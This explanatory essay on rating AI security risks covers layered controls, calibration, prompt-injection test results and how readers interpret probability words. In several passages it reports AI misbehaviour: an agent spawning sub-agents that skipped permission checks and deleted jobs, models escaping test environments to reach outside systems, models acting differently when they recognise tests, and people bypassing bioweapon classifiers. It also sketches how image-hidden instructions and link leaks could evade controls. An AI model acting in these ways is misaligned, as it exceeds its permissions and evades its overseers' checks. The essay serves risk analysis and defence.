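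The monitoring did not cover some use. In one incident that ai.rud.is describes, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed the missing jobs without the monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has expanded its monitoring to most other internal agentic use of its frontier models.

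### Dependence

Security teams often install several controls so that one can stop what another misses. Suppose a filter and a confirmation step each let through 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of attacks get past both, which is a risk reduction factor of 100.

Now suppose that one attack in twenty defeats both layers, perhaps because neither the filter nor the employee recognises its wording as an instruction. Each layer still lets through 10% of all attacks. These hard attacks account for 5 percentage points of that, so the other 5 points come from the remaining 95% of attacks, and each layer passes about 5.3% of those. If the layers are independent for these ordinary attacks, both fail on about 0.28% of them, which is 0.26% of all attacks. With the hard attacks included, about 5.3% of all attacks get past both layers.

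The combined factor is therefore 19 instead of 100. The first layer still reduces successful attacks tenfold, but the second reduces them only by a further factor of 1.9. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because each would let through 10% of attacks whether the combined factor was 19 or 100.

In the invented company, the layers could depend on each other. If the filter and the assistant use the same language model, an attack that fools one may fool the other. The confirmation step is also weak if the assistant writes the summary that the employee approves, because an attacker who controls the assistant could make it describe a leak as a routine reply. The step would be more independent if separate software displayed the actual recipient and the full message text.

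### How process safety gives credit for layers

Chemical engineers face the same problem with reactors, and many use layers-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often something starts to go wrong, then multiply that frequency by the chance that each protective layer fails when needed.

For example, the cooling on a reactor might fail once in ten years. An operator might fail to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and a relief valve might fail to open one time in 100. Multiplying 0.1 a year by 0.1 and 0.01 gives 0.0001 explosions a year, or one in 10,000 years.

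The method allows a layer into this multiplication only if the layer can prevent the harm by itself. The layer must also be independent of the fault that started the accident and of the other layers that receive credit. Finally, it must be auditable, which means that tests, inspections and records can confirm that it works as claimed. If the alarm uses the same temperature sensor as the cooling system, a single broken sensor could both cause the accident and silence the alarm. The engineers then give the alarm no credit, and the estimate becomes one explosion in 1,000 years.

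Giving no credit to a partly useful layer usually produces a smaller error than treating it as independent. In the example with two dependent layers, the true figure is 5.3%. Ignoring the second layer gives an estimate of 10%, which is too high by a factor of about 1.9, while treating the layers as independent gives 1%, which is too low by a factor of more than 5.

The numbers used in engineering are harder to transfer to AI security than the rules are. Engineers can often take failure rates from records of similar equipment, and equipment fails without anyone searching for the one fault that defeats every layer. An attacker does search for that fault, so the requirement for independence should, if anything, be stricter when someone is trying to break the system.

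### Anthropic's classifier gap

In February 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk that individuals or small groups with limited resources would use its models to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk "very low but not negligible". The safeguards described in its *Risk Report* (2026) include classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen. Anthropic tested them through bug bounties and simulated attacks, and manually vetted users who were exempt from them.

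Anthropic disclosed a gap in these safeguards in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic first deployed models with the blocking biological classifiers in May 2025. For about eleven months, until April 2026, the classifiers screened none of the exchanges on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

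The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It switched off blocking and also the logging of what the classifiers would have caught, so no alert reached a reviewer. In process safety terms, blocking and logging were not independent layers, because one setting disabled both. Without the log, the control also couldn't be audited in normal operation, and staff could find the missing alerts only by going back to the raw transcripts.

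Screening the contractors might have added another layer of protection, but Anthropic left that to outside vendors, many of which had no process that could stop even the low-resource attackers in Anthropic's own scenario. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance testing models with simulated attacks. The contractors were effectively exempt from the classifiers without the manual vetting that Anthropic listed for exempt users.

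After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5, one of its models, check every message that people had sent during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 | No reading reported |
| Deliberate simulated attacks | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
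| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but did find a handful of conversations with potentially dual-use content. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to the summary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic reasoned that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks.

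The review is reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the exchanges that mattered. The transcripts of simulated attacks also deserve more suspicion than sampling them implies, because a malicious person could have gained access through a job in that kind of testing. If 35 of those 378 transcripts had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in twenty. thezvi argues that even a conversation of one exchange could help an attacker substantially if they lacked only one piece of knowledge.

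In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

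Anthropic then raised its risk rating, from very low to low but not negligible according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), although it had found no evidence of harm. Anthropic reasoned that one such gap makes other unknown gaps more likely. This is a sensible reason to change a rating, since the discovery was evidence about how reliably the company applies its controls. Anthropic also retroactively revised its February risk rating to low.

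The February rating depended on an assumption about coverage that nobody had checked for these platforms. Anthropic now acknowledges that its earlier assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The problem was that the contractors' traffic never reached the classifiers, not that the classifiers were poor. A bug bounty hunter trying to trick them would have got the same results with or without this gap. Similarly, thezvi would expect a good share of the people who claim to have beaten the classifiers to have bypassed them rather than fooled them.

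The figure of 133 million exchanges doesn't show how much the gap weakened the control. That depends on how many would-be attackers were or could have become contractors, and on what they could have learned.

### Recording coverage in the register

A register that lists only "classifiers" or "filter" beside a low rating has no place for this kind of error to show up. The invented team could record the coverage of each control separately from its performance in tests:

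| Control | Covers | Known exceptions | How the team would notice a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming content | Text in emails and shared documents | Text inside images | A harmless test attack every day, which the filter should block |
| Confirmation step | Messages the assistant sends | Web links the assistant opens by itself | A daily comparison of confirmations with outgoing messages |

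These entries let a reader ask whether any of the 300 test attacks were hidden in images. The exceptions also show how an attack could avoid both controls by hiding instructions in an image and leaking the data through a web link.

Suppose 5% of real attempts take that route. At the success rates assumed earlier, those attempts succeed 0.4% of the time, as they would without either control, and the other 95% succeed 0.008% of the time. The average is about 0.028% per attempt, or a 2.7% chance of at least one leak in a year. This raises the likelihood rating from 1 to 2 and turns the total amber, so the team would have to change the rating from LOW even if the controls still passed every test on the covered routes.

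## Why are likelihood ratings in AI security hard to calibrate?

Probability estimates are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day can check this within months. The hypothetical security team makes only one forecast a year, and it gives a leak less than a 1% chance. At that rate it would expect less than one leak a century, so it can learn almost nothing about its calibration from its own history.

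### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is a common measure of forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose ten companies use similar AI assistants, and two of them have a leak within the year.

| Forecast | Brier score |
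|---|---|
| 1% for every company | 0.196 |
| 20% for every company | 0.160 |
| 60% for the two that had a leak, 10% for the other eight | 0.040 |
| LOW for every company | None |

The 20% forecast is perfectly calibrated, since two in ten companies had a leak. The forecast in the third row is less well calibrated, because the events it put at 60% happened every time. Its Brier score is still better because it separates the risky companies from the safer ones, and the score reflects both calibration and separation.

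The last forecast has no score because scoring requires a number, and the forecast was only a word. After two leaks, a team that said LOW could claim it had meant about 20%, and readers attach different probabilities to the same word. Written probability ranges make a rating easier to check. If all ten companies had a less than 1% chance of a leak, two or more leaks in a year would happen less than 0.5% of the time, so the two leaks would be strong evidence against a rating of 1.

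### What 300 clean tests can support

A hypothetical team has tried 300 test attacks, and none succeeded. But the team needs a yearly likelihood, which also depends on how many attacks occur in a year. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

An attack's true success rate can be above zero even if every test attempt fails. If the rate were 1%, a test of 300 attempts would produce no successes about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is 0.049. The 95% upper bound on the rate after 300 failures is therefore about 1%. The rule of three generalizes this result to *n* independent attempts without a success, for which the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

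If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing a leak, 100 attempts a year give a 63% chance of at least one leak that year, which is a 5 on the team's scale. The tests alone therefore don't rule out any rating from 1 to 5.

The company expects about 100 attempts a year, so its 300 tests represent about three years of attacks. Three years without a leak can't show that leaks happen less than once a century. To bring the upper bound on the chance of a leak below 1% a year, the team would need about 30,000 tests without a leak, or 300 years of attacks. If one of those attacks succeeded, the team would need about 47,000 tests.

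The clean result could plausibly have occurred even if the controls did nothing. The yearly chance of a leak would then still be 20 to 50%, as in the pre-control rating, and the chance that three years' worth of attacks would all fail would be 12.5% (0.5³) to 51% (0.8³). If the controls work as claimed, that chance is at least 97%. The result is therefore about two to eight times as likely if the controls work as if they do nothing. A team that began with even odds between these two possibilities should now be 65 to 89% confident in its controls, which leaves an 11 to 35% chance that the risk hasn't fallen at all.

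These calculations assume that test attacks succeed as often as real ones, that the results are independent, and that the tested system stays in use all year. The evidence is stronger if test attacks are more likely to succeed than real ones. For example, if each test attack is 100 times as likely to succeed as a real one, 300 tests with no successful attacks put the upper bound for real attacks at about 0.01% per attempt. That is low enough to support the team's rating, but the team would need evidence for the factor of 100.

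Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released with the model in July, gives a real example of such a result. Anthropic tested the model in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts in each. With its strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.23% per attempt. At 100 attempts a year, that bound gives a 21% yearly chance of at least one success, or a 4 on the invented scale.

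The true rate could be far lower than this bound, because professional testers wrote the attacks and Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model was certain to see them. Many real attacks may never reach the model. Still, even a careful test with a perfect score is much too small to show that the yearly risk is below 1%.

### Repeated attempts are not independent

In the same browser test, attempts within a scenario tended to succeed or fail together. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. If attempts had been independent, ten per scenario would have produced at least one success in about 40 of the 129 scenarios. Only 11 scenarios had any successes, and about four in ten attempts in those scenarios succeeded.

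Failure rates also rise with repeated attempts on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems with simulated attacks. The benchmark uses attacks that people submitted in public competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, gives Opus 5's failure rates on it as 0.4% after one attempt, 3.6% after ten and 4.8% after fifteen.

Longer runs are available for older models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for up to 100 attempts, and VentureBeat describes a test of Opus 4.6 with up to 200. The last column below shows what the result would have been if the attempts were independent.

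| Model | Success after one attempt | Success after repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 37.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |

The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. In every row, repeated attempts succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent, but repetition still greatly increases the attacker's chances. A single-attempt success rate therefore badly understates the risk from someone who can keep trying.

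The outcomes of repeated attacks are dependent because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks on 100 assistants succeed 1% of the time on average. Every assistant might fail 1% of the time, or one might always fail while the other 99 never do. After 100 attempts on each assistant, about 63 will have failed at least once in the first case, and only one in the second. A company with a single assistant can't tell from the average which case applies.

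Dependence between attacks therefore makes the yearly risk lower than the simple formula suggests, but it also makes clean test results weaker evidence. If the hypothetical team's 300 attacks were 30 minor variations on each of ten ideas, the team might have run only ten independent tests. Even if all ten came back clean, about a quarter of all attack ideas could still work.

### A stronger attacker

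Attackers can also improve. For coding tasks, Anthropic uses an automated attacker from Gray Swan that gets 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. In the September card, Anthropic reports results for both versions on the same 40 scenarios, with and without its probes, which check incoming content for hidden instructions.

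| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Earlier attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The attack success rate per attempt against Opus 5 rose 34-fold, though the model had not changed. Fable 5.1 was the weakest of the three models against the earlier attacker but the strongest against the new one when probes were on. A team that chose a model based on the earlier results might have chosen differently a little later.

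The measured effect of the control changed too. On Sonnet 5, the probes reduced successful attempts by a factor of 3.3 against the earlier attacker but only 1.2 against the stronger one. On Fable 5.1, the factor stayed near 4.5. A risk reduction factor measured with one attacker on one model may therefore be wrong for another attacker or model.

The 90.93% figure doesn't measure how often real attacks on Opus 5 succeed. Gray Swan trained both attackers on the scenarios in the test. Anthropic points out that real attackers risk detection with each attempt and usually don't know the system they are targeting. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a stress test. It found at least one successful attack in all 40 scenarios, compared with 27 for the earlier attacker.

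In the invented register, the attack success rate can therefore change even if the assistant doesn't. If outsiders learn a better attack in June, the team's January tests no longer represent typical attackers.

### Systems that change between ratings

The likelihood in the invented register covers a year, but a new AI model often replaces the old one sooner than that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 appeared on September 22, two months after the one for Opus 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to a version that was about ten weeks old. Strictly speaking, a company that switches to each new model would need a new set of tests every time.

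Newer models are often harder to attack, but not always. Opus 5.5 roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reported. According to VentureBeat, however, OpenAI's robustness score for prompt injection fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resists, the share that succeed rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, or about 18-fold.

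A safeguard against one risk can increase another, so a model can become easier to attack while keeping its name. In July, Anthropic reported that 0.56% of the automated attacker's attempts on Opus 5 succeeded in coding tasks. In September, the figure was 2.68% on what appears to be the same test. By then, Anthropic had started including the effect of another safeguard, a classifier that passes risky cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The older model handled 57% of the requests that got a valid response, which probably explains most of the increase. The results for Fable 5.1 support this explanation. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, while 9.77% succeeded in those that Opus 4.8 answered.

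A short lapse in controls can change a yearly rating. Suppose the invented assistant normally leaks in 0.008% of attempts, but an update disables both controls and the rate rises to 0.4%. If the team takes two months to notice, about 17 of the year's 100 attempts arrive during the lapse. The chance of at least one leak in the year is then about 7%, which raises the rating from 1 to 3.

A model can also behave differently in tests than in everyday use because it recognises that it is being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. This matters most for risks that come from the model's own behaviour. For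 prompt injection, the larger worry is probably that real attackers will use routes the testers didn't think of.

### Incidents are few and hard to count

A team could avoid some of these problems by counting real leaks instead of test results, though it would need data from many companies. If 100 companies all rate a leak at under 1% a year, they should expect at most about one leak a year between them. Five leaks in a year would be good evidence that the ratings are too low. But if the companies notice and report only one leak in five, a true yearly rate of 5% would look like 1%, and the ratings would seem accurate.

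Counts of AI security incidents depend heavily on who is looking for them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, describes three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, which its operators had not intended. A count made before the review would have missed these cases.

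In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four further kinds of behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It left out some details, including the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had good reasons for these omissions, but they make it harder for outsiders to use the cases as data. Estimating a base rate (how often a given kind of event has happened in a defined population and period) also requires the number of occasions on which nothing went wrong.

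### How consistently professionals rate the same flaw

When data are scarce, ratings depend on professional judgement. Ordinary software security provides some evidence about how consistent that judgement is. Many companies rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The rater answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network, and a formula turns the answers into a severity score from 0 to 10. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, states that CVSS measures severity, not risk. It is still a useful test case because professionals have written rules and worked examples to follow, which many risk registers lack.

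*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work. Each person rated four of eight flaws. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% said an attacker could exploit it over a network, and 30% said the attack was local. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 40% chose network and 60% chose local. The researchers classed agreement on both flaws as poor.

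Nine months later, 59 of the professionals who took part rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave severity ratings that differed from their first ones, although the flaws had not changed. The 68% is a share of people, so if it includes everyone who changed at least one of their four ratings, as few as 17% of the ratings may have changed.

The results may overstate the usual level of disagreement. The researchers chose questions that experts had described as problematic, although the questions were about common types of flaw. They also tested people individually. Participants said that about ten people usually take part in a rating at work, and a group may correct some individual errors.

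More experience may not make raters better calibrated. Wunder and colleagues found that incorrect answers were more closely related to unclear questions in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) than to participants' experience or knowledge of the documents. They also describe an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, with 384 participants, in which 38% of the ratings differed in severity level from those in the official US database. In their own survey, about 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, and 80% still found it useful.

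Consistency doesn't guarantee calibration, because a whole team can agree on a likelihood that is far too low. But if the same person would rate the same risk 1 in January and 2 in October, a drop from 2 to 1 in the register may have nothing to do with a control. In the invented register, one level of likelihood separates green from amber.

### A score that can be checked

FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates, for each publicly listed flaw, the probability that someone will exploit it in the next 30 days. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the model's inputs include the flaw's age and vendor, mentions of it online, and whether code that exploits it is public. EPSS updates its scores daily and doesn't label them with words such as LOW. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) notes that FIRST regularly retrains the model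 on recent exploitation patterns, so it can follow some changes in attackers' behaviour.

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a software flaw. To check these forecasts against events, it grouped flaws by forecast and compared each group's forecast with the share that attackers had exploited. The two generally agreed. About 76% of the forecasts were 2% or less, and the flaws that attackers exploited had a median forecast of 5.7%. A low forecast followed by an attack isn't necessarily an error, because if thousands of flaws each have a 2% forecast, attackers should exploit some of them.

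*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports a Brier score of 0.0162 for a later version and calls it very low. However, low scores are easy to get when exploitation is rare. If attackers exploit 1.6% of flaws in a period, a forecaster who gives every flaw a 1.6% chance gets almost the same score without distinguishing between them. Comparing forecasts with outcomes by group gives better evidence of calibration.

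A company can also combine these probabilities. If a network has 50 flaws, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being exploited in the next 30 days, the chance that attackers exploit at least one in that time is about 33%.

EPSS doesn't account for a company's controls or the damage an attack would cause. It is trained only on exploitation that someone has detected, and outsiders can't fully examine it because FIRST doesn't share the underlying data or the model. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) says EPSS still produces false alarms and misses some flaws that attackers go on to exploit.

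Forecasts of this kind are possible because a shared list gives each software flaw a unique number. Security firms also watch for exploitation across many networks, and because each forecast covers only 30 days, thousands can be checked every month.

The prompt injection rates that Anthropic published in 2026 estimate how often an attack succeeds in a test once someone tries it. They are not equivalent to EPSS, which estimates whether real attackers will exploit a flaw at all. Results from different developers are also hard to combine. VentureBeat warns against comparing OpenAI's score of 0.963 against known attacks with Anthropic's rates, which measure how often an adaptive attacker succeeds.

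A counterpart to EPSS for prompt injection would need reports of real attempts and failures from many companies, with enough detail about each system to group similar ones. Grouping them would be difficult because the same model can be safe in one company and exposed in another, depending on what it reads and what it is allowed to do.

The invented team could also make forecasts that it can score much sooner. Each month, it could state the probability that the filter will miss at least one of the team's daily harmless test attacks, and the probability that more than ten real attempts will arrive. After two years, it would have 24 outcomes for each question. Bad scores would be a reason to doubt the numbers behind the team's rating of the chance of a leak as under 1%, though good scores wouldn't prove that rating correct.

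## What is lost when residual risk is reported only as "low"?

The invented security team defines LOW as a less than 1% chance per year of losing between $1 million and $10 million. An executive who receives only the word has to guess both the chance and the size of the loss. Research on words for probability suggests that the executive will probably overestimate the chance, and that two executives will often guess differently.

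### What readers take a word to mean

In March 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later how likely that meant. Kent had meant about a 65% chance, while the official and his staff had assumed a much lower one. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A risk workshop can make the same mistake if its members agree to rate a residual risk LOW but have different probabilities in mind.

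A similar misunderstanding may have contributed to the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), US military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". He took this to mean that the odds were good.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that tied five phrases to numbers. "Almost certainly not", for example, meant 7%, give or take about 5 points. Some of Kent's colleagues objected that the chart gave language a false precision, and he gave up on printing it in every estimate. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey by Wark, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

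Other organisations did publish such charts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines "very unlikely" as a probability under 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers follow these definitions. They gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences taken or adapted from an IPCC report, and asked what probability the writers had intended in each. One group saw only the words, and another could open the table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each phrase, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

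| Term | IPCC definition | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, numbers beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the sentence, readers gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same median probability. Access to the table of definitions made little difference. Only 7.5% of people with the table gave a range for "very unlikely" that fell entirely within the IPCC's, compared with 4.6% of those who saw only the words. Putting numbers beside the words helped more, reducing the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

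Some of the error may have come from the wording of the sentences. Three of the six with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, such as a statement that heat waves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. The researchers averaged each person's answers for a term, so someone who answered 5% twice, and 90% once after missing the "not", would average 33%.

However, the general pattern has held up in a much larger survey. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the IPCC's words for likelihood to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the writers intended. Adding numbers beside the words increased the share of interpretations of "very unlikely" that matched the definition, but only from 16% to 32%.

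*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of showing readers the numerical range that a probability term stands for. The study gave 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and measured how far each person's range for a term overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw no definitions and 66% for those who saw the range in brackets after the term. Linking to a table helped much less, as did a note that appeared when readers hovered over the term. Readers may not look at a separate key. In an earlier survey by Budescu's group, participants opened theirs only one time in eight. A security team would therefore do better to write "LOW (under 1% a year)" in the register than to define LOW on another sheet.

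Official definitions also differ. US intelligence agencies define "very unlikely" as 5 to 20%, so a 15% chance is "very unlikely" in an intelligence report but only "unlikely" in an IPCC report.

Another remedy is to define each word as readers already use it. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built such definitions from survey data in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. According to Budescu, about 40% of readings in Australian and British samples matched these definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. This approach is less useful to the invented team, which needs a label for chances under 1%, because people naturally use "very unlikely" for a range that extends well above 10%.

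The studies so far tested words such as "unlikely", whereas a register usually has levels such as LOW. The European avalanche danger scale is closer to a register because it has five levels, from "low" to "very high". In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 320 users of Scottish avalanche forecasts how likely one person crossing a large, steep slope would be to trigger an avalanche at each level. For "low", the median answer was 5% and the mean was 8.7%.

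The median answers for the other four levels were 22%, 50%, 70% and 90%, which are fairly even steps, but avalanche services intend the danger to rise much more sharply from one level to the next. Professional forecasters made the same mistake as the public, and both groups overestimated the probabilities.

An executive who also took LOW to mean 5% would overestimate the risk by a factor of at least five. But the avalanche survey may exaggerate this tendency, because it accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 100, so nobody could answer 0.1%. The answers for "low" also changed depending on whether the question asked for a percentage or a number of avalanches in 100 crossings. Medical research has found a similar tendency to read words for small risks as fairly large probabilities. In the studies pooled in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, people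 took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average.

### What rounding does to accuracy

Even if everyone understood LOW the same way, it would be less precise than a number. People who prefer words often argue that nothing is lost, because the judgement behind the word was never that precise. Friedman and colleagues tested this argument on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts answered 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

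The forecasters had given percentages. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, and calculated how much this worsened the Brier score. They used two bands to represent phrases such as "we judge", three for low, medium and high confidence, and seven for a typical list of probability words. They also tried the seven unequal bands that US intelligence agencies now recommend.

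| Forecasters | Seven official bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

These are average losses, and the superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Using a well-chosen list of seven words reduced accuracy very little for most people, but the best forecasters lost far more. Some of their losses look very large partly because their scores were so good to begin with, and the median losses are much smaller (10.2% with seven equal bands and 54.7% with three).

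If a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0004, where lower is better. Rounding the forecast to the midpoint of the lowest of three equal bands changes it to 16.7% and raises the score to 0.028, about 70 times as high. If the event does happen, rounding improves the score from 0.96 to 0.69. Over many forecasts, this rounding makes scores worse only if events the forecaster puts at 2% happen less than about 9% of the time. Rounding can therefore help forecasters who are too sure that something won't happen.

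The results at the bottom of the scale fit this explanation. Friedman and colleagues looked separately at forecasts from 0 to 14%, the lowest of the seven equal bands. Rounding made the superforecasters' scores worse by a median of 32.2%. For forecasters as a whole, it improved the median score by 0.5% but made the mean score 3.4% worse. The evidence that precision helps ordinary forecasters is therefore weakest for unlikely events, which include most of the risks that a security team rates LOW.

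The study also can't show whether anyone can tell a 0.9% yearly risk from a 0.01% one. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and most gave multiples of five or ten percentage points. The Brier score also barely changes with differences this small. Forecasting 0.9% when the true chance is 0.01% adds only about 0.00008 to the expected score, while forecasting 70% when the true chance is 60% adds 0.01.

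The study is more relevant to the larger probabilities in a register, such as the 20 to 50% chance of a leak before controls. It also gives some reason to think that security staff could learn to make useful numerical estimates, because people who had an hour of training in probability, or who worked in teams, could make finer distinctions than others. Education and numeracy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill.

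### Adding up low risks

Differences in probability that barely affect a Brier score can matter a lot to an organisation with many risks. Suppose the invented company's register has 40 independent risks, all rated "under 1% a year". The chance that at least one of them occurs in a year depends on where in that band the risks are.

| | Each risk at 0.9% a year | Each risk at 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|
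| One risk, one year | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| One risk, five years | 4.4% | 0.05% |
| Forty risks, one year | 30% | 0.4% |
| Forty risks, five years | 84% | 2% |

The company should expect a serious event about every three years in the first column, but could go for centuries without one in the second. In both cases, the register would show 40 entries marked LOW. Even if every risk rose ninetyfold between reviews, from 0.01% to 0.9%, the ratings would stay the same because both values fall within the LOW band. This is again the range compression of ordinal scales, but here it accumulates across the whole register.

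The written band gives executives an upper limit on the combined risk, which the word LOW alone does not. If each of the 40 risks is under 1%, the chance of at least one event in a year is below about 33% when the risks are independent, and below 40% however they are related. To keep that chance below 5%, executives would need 40 independent risks to average no more than about 0.13% each, and they couldn't tell from either version of the register whether the company met that target.

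They couldn't set a sensible budget either. Suppose each event would cost $5 million. A risk of 0.9% a year then has an expected annual loss of $45,000, and a risk of 0.01% has one of $500. On average, a control that costs $20,000 a year and removes the risk entirely is worth buying in the first case but not in the second.

The risks in a real register are rarely independent. If all 40 relied on the same filter, its failure could cause many of the events in the same year. In the extreme case, either all 40 events happen in a year or none does. At 0.9% each, the chance of a year with any event is then 0.9%, but the company suffers all 40 in that year. The expected number of events is 0.36 a year whether or not the risks are independent. The executives would need both the probabilities and a list of the controls that the risks share to judge how bad a single year could be.

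### Probability, severity and confidence

The word LOW can describe a small probability, a small loss or a combination of the two. In the invented register, it describes a total below 6, which several quite different risks can have:

| Risk, rated LOW | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant leaks confidential data through prompt injection | Under 1% (1) | $1 million to $10 million (4) | 300 test attacks, none successful |
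| The assistant sends a harmless internal notice to the wrong team | 20–50% (4) | Under $10,000 (1) | Several years of helpdesk records |
| An outsider takes control of the assistant and deletes the company's files and backups | Under 1% (1) | Over $10 million (5) | The team's judgement |

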